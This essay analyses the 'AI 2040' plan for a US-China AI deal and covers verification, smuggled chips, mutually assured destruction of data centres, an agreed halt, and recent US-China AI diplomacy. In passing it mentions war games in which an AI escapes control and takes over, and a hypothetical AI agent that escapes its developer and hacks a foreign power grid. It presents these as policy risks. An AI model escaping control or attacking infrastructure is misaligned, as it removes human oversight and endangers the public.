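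To anyone who thinks a hidden project would be much faster, Kokotajlo replies that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months with their far larger data centres, so the current race is even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good argument for making a deal, but it is less reassuring about whether the deal would hold. The open projects would be paused at the ceiling while the hidden one kept advancing and could read everything they published.

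Smuggling makes the 98.5 per cent figure look optimistic. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million). For 660,000 to be only 1.5 per cent of a country's chips, the country would need 44 million in total. The stock of chips is growing quickly, and China could declare any smuggled chips it knew about. But Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where they all are. It could not then prove its good faith, and the United States would suspect a secret project.

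The monitoring equipment is not ready either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, found that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install special-purpose hardware in each data centre and build another data centre, trusted by both sides, to check the work without revealing its contents. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on such technology.

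David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), points out that for now a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Kokotajlo thinks this would work, since inspectors can feel that the chips are cold, but customers would be unable to use them. He estimates that a crash programme could have the new system running in 6 to 18 months, and that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, uses the history of nuclear arms control to argue for doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

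### Destroying data centres instead of fighting

Companies would keep building data centres during the deal, so its collapse would become more dangerous every year. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the plan's own figures to estimate how much faster an intelligence explosion would become. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

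AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's new data centres but would expect to lose its own. One way to arrange this is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival country. The other, cruder way is for the United States to build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and for China to build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or wreck the other's machines without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. Both would be left with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

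Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of deterring a superintelligence project by threatening to sabotage it. Unlike in MAIM, governments would agree in advance to make the sabotage easy. Kokotajlo hopes this would give them an "off-ramp" from a third world war.

In the preventive war model's original example of a fast shift in power, war is worth 45 to the declining state, B, and the best peace it can expect after the shift is worth 25. If destroying A's data centres prevented the shift, B could hope for a peace worth up to 70, minus whatever it lost when A retaliated against B's data centres. B would therefore rather destroy data centres than go to war, as long as it lost less than 25 from the retaliation.

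But if each side would lose 60 in a war, as it might in a nuclear one, B would not start one even if it were certain that A was breaking out. Suppose B would lose 20 if its data centres were destroyed, and expects to lose 45 if A breaks out. B would then destroy A's data centres once it thought a breakout was more than 44 per cent likely. This threat might well deter A from trying. But B might also act on a suspicion that was more likely to be wrong than right, in a crisis where it would otherwise have done nothing, and A might not limit its response to data centres. Between nuclear powers, the arrangement therefore makes cheating riskier but adds a way for a false alarm to lead to conflict.

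The "bloodless" version also depends on the host countries. Chinese soldiers would have to enter Mongolia and American soldiers Canada, perhaps past guards or foreign staff. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to hurt a rival. Kokotajlo thinks some countries would accept the risk for money and for the influence they would gain from also being able to threaten to destroy the machines. The two governments would then have another party to negotiate with in a crisis.

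### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles expects the other side to launch too. Davidson points out that under this plan, the same expectation of retaliation would discourage a government from punishing the other for breaking the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. By then the United States might already have pulled ahead and copied its model weights and algorithms to somewhere safe.

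The punishment would also have to go well beyond data centres, because a country that cheated could soon rebuild if it kept its chip factories and robots. The plan therefore puts these in special zones that the rival could destroy as well. By 2036–37 in the story, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs and machines do most of the work. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and doubts that any government would do it.

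Kokotajlo wants governments to lose a lot by destroying data centres, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He accepts that they might not go through with it if a company seemed to have a fairly safe route to superintelligence. But he argues that the danger would then probably be lower than it is today, and the world would have had several more years to prepare. His argument relies on governments judging the danger correctly, but he thinks the plan is most likely to fail by regulators mistakenly approving something dangerous.

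Davidson suggests that governments could let very reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval once the systems detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, as the Soviet "dead hand" was supposed to, but it would leave nobody to stop a mistaken attack.

### Disputes, alarms and unequal losses

*AI 2040* explains in detail how governments would see and destroy compute, but not how they would settle disagreements. This is the main objection in a LessWrong essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both agree to a ban. The critic asks whether the plan would regularly lead to standoffs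 like the Cuban missile crisis.

Agreements usually narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures do. The critic suspects that the plan omits a dispute procedure because none would be acceptable to both countries. Two equal partners can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better idea, but still thought open research and the threat of destruction were a significant improvement on having no deal.

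That may be true, but as the critic answered, the gap could stop governments from signing. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, whereas the deal would give their greatest rival a definite way to cripple their economy. A default rule might help, such as keeping a new training method banned until both governments approve it. This would settle some disputes quickly, though it would give the more cautious government a veto.

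The dangers of AI would also come with no warning as clear as a missile launch. Washington and Moscow can detect incoming missiles by radar, and each knows that the other can too. The critic compares AI to a world in which the only warning comes from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Kokotajlo concedes that some dangers would be ambiguous. Open research would at least let rival companies and outside scientists debate the dangers in public, and slower progress would give regulators time to learn. These measures should improve governments' judgement, but a public debate could easily last longer than the two weeks that an intelligence explosion might take by 2033.

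The two economies might not depend equally on AI chips. The critic imagines China destroying both countries' data centres because it expects to suffer less than the United States from the loss. Davidson's figures suggest that America could be tempted too. In the plan's version of 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Both also keep some older chips in storage, out of the other's reach. America has 80 per cent of these and China has 8 per cent. If both sides lost their new data centres, America would go from having less than twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much. It might lose more wealth than China and still improve its position in a race for superintelligence.

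### Whether the two governments would want the deal

In the story, China signs because it is losing the race. The critic isn't sure China will believe it is losing. By the critic's estimate, America's lead in AI models is only about eight months, and China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and much else. The plan's author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both governments have to want a deal at the same time, which seems most likely when neither is confident of winning.

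Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe time is on their side. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, but did not call for slowing down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. *AI 2040* would let China catch up in research, but the lasting American lead in compute could still be a problem.

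American politics may be just as difficult. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan objected that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government alarmed by AI companies might take them over. That would turn the separate companies into a national project, which the plan is meant to avoid. The reader doubted that the United States could both have a deal with China and leave superintelligence in private hands.

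Kokotajlo admits a major deal looks unlikely now but thinks governments can change their minds very fast. His team has run about 100 war games, and in several the American and Chinese players agreed to unplug their data centres, usually after an AI had escaped control. He now wishes the story had begun with domestic US regulation. The US government could, for example, require companies to spend 80 per cent of their compute on serving customers, then ask China to do something similar. China might catch up a little, but he expects its progress to slow too because so much of it copies American work.

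Governments could also use monitoring on this scale for surveillance, since the plan would let them tap the data centres that run AI for customers. According to the LessWrong essay, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers with a firm guarantee that nobody stored their conversations. The limit for chips without any such guarantee is 100 billion, a million times higher. The plan's author replied that it would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives other than a complete shutdown.

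Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the rules would cover specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, not phones and laptops. This addresses concerns about home computers but not about what people type into an AI service. The monitoring might also help each government spy on the other's economy. Kokotajlo would like inspectors to bring an AI system, which nobody has built yet, that would examine a data centre, report only whether the centre is following the rules, and then be destroyed.

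### An agreed halt

Halting AI development would also prevent a sudden shift in power. The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a monitored site. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. MIRI accepts that this would give up America's lead, cost industry a great deal and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

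A halt is easier to verify in one respect, because any large training run would be a violation in itself, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan for atomic energy. Under *AI 2040*, experts would have to judge whether each large run was safe. But a halt also has to control what researchers discover. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would today. Preventing this would mean watching scientists as well as machines, which the American consultants of 1946 thought hopeless.

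Davidson suggests a middle course, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let companies improve their software slowly. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, though he notes that governments can destroy a data centre but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to be harder to align than larger versions of familiar ones.

| | *AI 2040* | Davidson's variant | Agreed halt |
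|---|---|---|---|
| What continues | New data centres, and better AI up to a common ceiling | Slow software progress on existing chips | Use of today's AI |
| What inspectors must check | Where nearly all chips are, and what research runs on them | That nobody is adding chips, and how fast software improves | That nobody exceeds the training limit or does banned research |
| How long it must last | About ten years, or longer if alignment takes longer | Until companies can safely build superintelligence | Until companies can safely build superintelligence, perhaps decades |
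| If it collapses | A much faster race, unless both sides destroy the new compute | A somewhat faster race, slowed by the time it takes to build data centres | A race from near where it stopped, if chip stocks have not grown |

Alexander gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. The first is that treaties break down over time. New START lasted longer than most, but Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is that a hidden project would eventually succeed, and the third is that cheaper training would one day put dangerous AI within reach of an ordinary university laboratory. A halt would face the same three problems, and it would probably have to last longer because scientists would have to solve alignment without help from more advanced AI. Kokotajlo doubts that humans could do this alone in ten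 years. He says he might support a halt instead if he became convinced that agreements could hold for decades.

Under *AI 2040*, governments could let the open projects speed up if they suspected that a secret one was catching up. A halt would rule out this response, so even a slow secret project might eventually gain a decisive advantage, though it would have no new published research to copy.

Kokotajlo's team has also run about ten war games that began with the two countries already interested in a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. These usually went better than the others. But in roughly two of them, the players limited compute without opening up research, and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and the AI took over. A few games run by the plan's own supporters are weak evidence, but they illustrate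 a problem that a halt would also face. The extra years are useful only if researchers make progress on safety before a new government ends the halt.

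## What Washington and Beijing agreed from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have accepted far less than *AI 2040* calls for. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to talk regularly about AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has proposed developing advanced AI together, and they have set no joint limits on what their companies may build.

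| Date | What they accepted | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| May 2026 | Government talks about AI | Announcements after the Beijing summit |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written lists |
| September 2026 | A future memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication | China's written list |
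| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Remarks by the US Treasury Secretary |

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The talks did not resume before President Biden left office.

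Biden and Xi Jinping made a more specific commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account contained the same commitment. Both could accept it easily because neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the United States had already adopted the rule for itself in 2022. The commitment covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still report an attack that wasn't happening and leave a president a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. Neither government can check the other's compliance.

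President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to launch government talks on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the meeting had made discussion of AI more pragmatic and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. CSIS, an American think tank, thought Beijing mainly wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). Both could be right, because a government can want to buy time and also worry about AI.

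Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. After the visit, each government published its own list of results. China's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes AI as the seventh of eight items.

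The passages on AI are nearly identical. In China's version, the two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the American version, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), they "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not mention this and uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people.

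Both texts promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident. The United States had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, the governments were still developing the channel on 12 November and also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. This exchange would be a modest version of the joint safety research that some Chinese and American writers favour, and would fall well short of a joint laboratory.

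### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's "safety risks" and keep AI under human control. In the Chinese account, this was Xi's view rather than a joint promise, and the two sides agreed only to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

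That wording comes from the Chinese government's website. On Xinhua's own website, Xi warns of "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but the difference could matter in negotiations. Talks about safety could cover only accidents, while security talks would probably include spying and weapons, which both governments are much less willing to discuss openly.

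The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a firmer agreement on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second rule is much weaker, because it would let machines run smaller operations, such as shooting down a drone, without a human. A small clash between automated systems could still grow into a large one, which is how Brundage imagines a "flash war" beginning.

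The account on the Chinese government's website mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A rule on human involvement would also be very hard to verify. An officer who approves every suggestion from a computer within two seconds is technically involved, and a software update could end the need for the officer's approval.

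### How an incident channel could prevent a war

An incident channel deals with private information, one of Fearon's causes of war. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into the network that runs a Chinese power grid. Washington knows this is an accident, but Beijing might see it as the start of an attack.

Suppose Beijing puts the chance that it is under attack at 30 per cent and will retaliate if its estimate is above 20 per cent. Washington then explains which computers the agent is using and how to block it. If Washington would send such a message after 90 per cent of accidents but during only 40 per cent of real attacks, the message lowers Beijing's estimate to 16 per cent and Beijing holds back. A simple denial would not help if an attacker would be just as likely to send one, so the message has to include something an attacker would rather keep secret.

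Once a channel exists, silence also becomes more alarming. With the same figures, Beijing's estimate rises from 30 to 72 per cent if Washington sends nothing. Washington might be silent because the company responsible has not yet noticed the escape or is slow to admit it. The missing definition of an incident matters because Washington might also have decided that the event did not count as one.

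Berkowitz writes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline was really a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, and the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, not to join the war.

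American experience with China has been less encouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The memorandum that the two militaries plan to conclude might help prevent such refusals. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need to get used to talking before a crisis begins. But as the empty schoolhouse in Moscow showed, an agreement to set up a channel does not guarantee that anyone will build it.

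### Why the shift in power remains

Even a perfect incident channel would not affect the main cause of preventive war. In the original example, the declining state attacks because it expects to lose 45 from the shift in power and peace can make up only 25 of that, and quicker contact between the two leaders would not change either number.

The regular dialogue could help more than the channel if the declining state were overestimating the danger. Suppose Beijing believed AI would raise America's later chance of victory from 50 to 95 per cent, but the true figure was 70. Learning the truth would lower Beijing's expected loss from 45 to 20 percentage points, and it would no longer want war. But neither government has promised to tell the other how capable its best systems are, and a government that was about to pull far ahead would have good reason to keep quiet.

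Human control does not solve the problem of preventive war either, because people start such wars deliberately. The promises of 2024 and 2026 protect against machines that act without permission and against misunderstandings about what happened. A shared project would not remove these dangers, so the incident channel would be useful even if the two countries developed AI together.

### Chips and the American lead

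American chip policy works against sharing. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Trump has relaxed the rules at times, and Bessent said the H200 was still the best AI chip that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were building up their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

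On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. According to AsiaOne, the new measures cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Washington is trying to stop such rentals, which would be a natural first step towards joint access.

The United States could use the restrictions as a bargaining chip, since China wants them lifted. But the American government regards its lead in AI as protection. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. In September Trump wrote that the United States was "leading China, and all others", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Because the government thinks it is ahead, it will likely demand large concessions in return for giving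 up its lead.

Many in China think time is on their side. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions, but thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Some of this is propaganda, just as some of Trump's confidence is salesmanship. But if leaders on both sides believe time favors them, neither has much reason to share control now.

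ABC News reports that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and that China has accused the United States of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry". A joint laboratory would give each side much more to steal, so each would lose much more if its suspicions of the other were correct.

### China's proposal for a world AI body

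China has proposed more international cooperation than the United States has, but it has not proposed joint development of the most capable systems. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing wants to base in Shanghai. It would help countries coordinate their rules and give developing countries better access to AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

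Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can use them, including Americans. This narrows the gap between countries, but it is easier for a country that is behind. China gains customers and influence by releasing models a little weaker than the best American ones, while the United States would give up its lead if it released its best models.

The Trump administration opposes a world body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). A joint laboratory run by the United States and China would not need a world body, but the same officials would probably oppose it because it would still give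 a foreign government power over American AI.

Rivalry over who leads a world AI body could also divide countries into blocs. China wants the headquarters in Shanghai, while OpenAI has suggested a body led by the United States. Like the satellite organizations Intelsat and Intersputnik, each might attract countries friendly to its founder but do little to reassure the rival power.

### Calls for a slowdown

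In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on chips and slow China's progress.

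China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported. Amodei may be right that the United States needs a lead in order to slow down safely, but the plan looks to Beijing much as the American plan of 1946 looked to Moscow, because the country that is behind would have to accept limits while its rival kept the advantage.

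Trump objects for the opposite reason, saying that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's plan therefore preserves more of the American lead than Beijing wants and risks more of it than Trump will accept. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, conclude that neither country is ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about.

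Some people close to the Chinese government also want more cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for it. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but also unnecessary for now. She thought Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI was dangerous to both countries, which would make it politically easier for others to do more.

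The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to finish negotiating tariff cuts, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, thought both sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI, such as farm exports.
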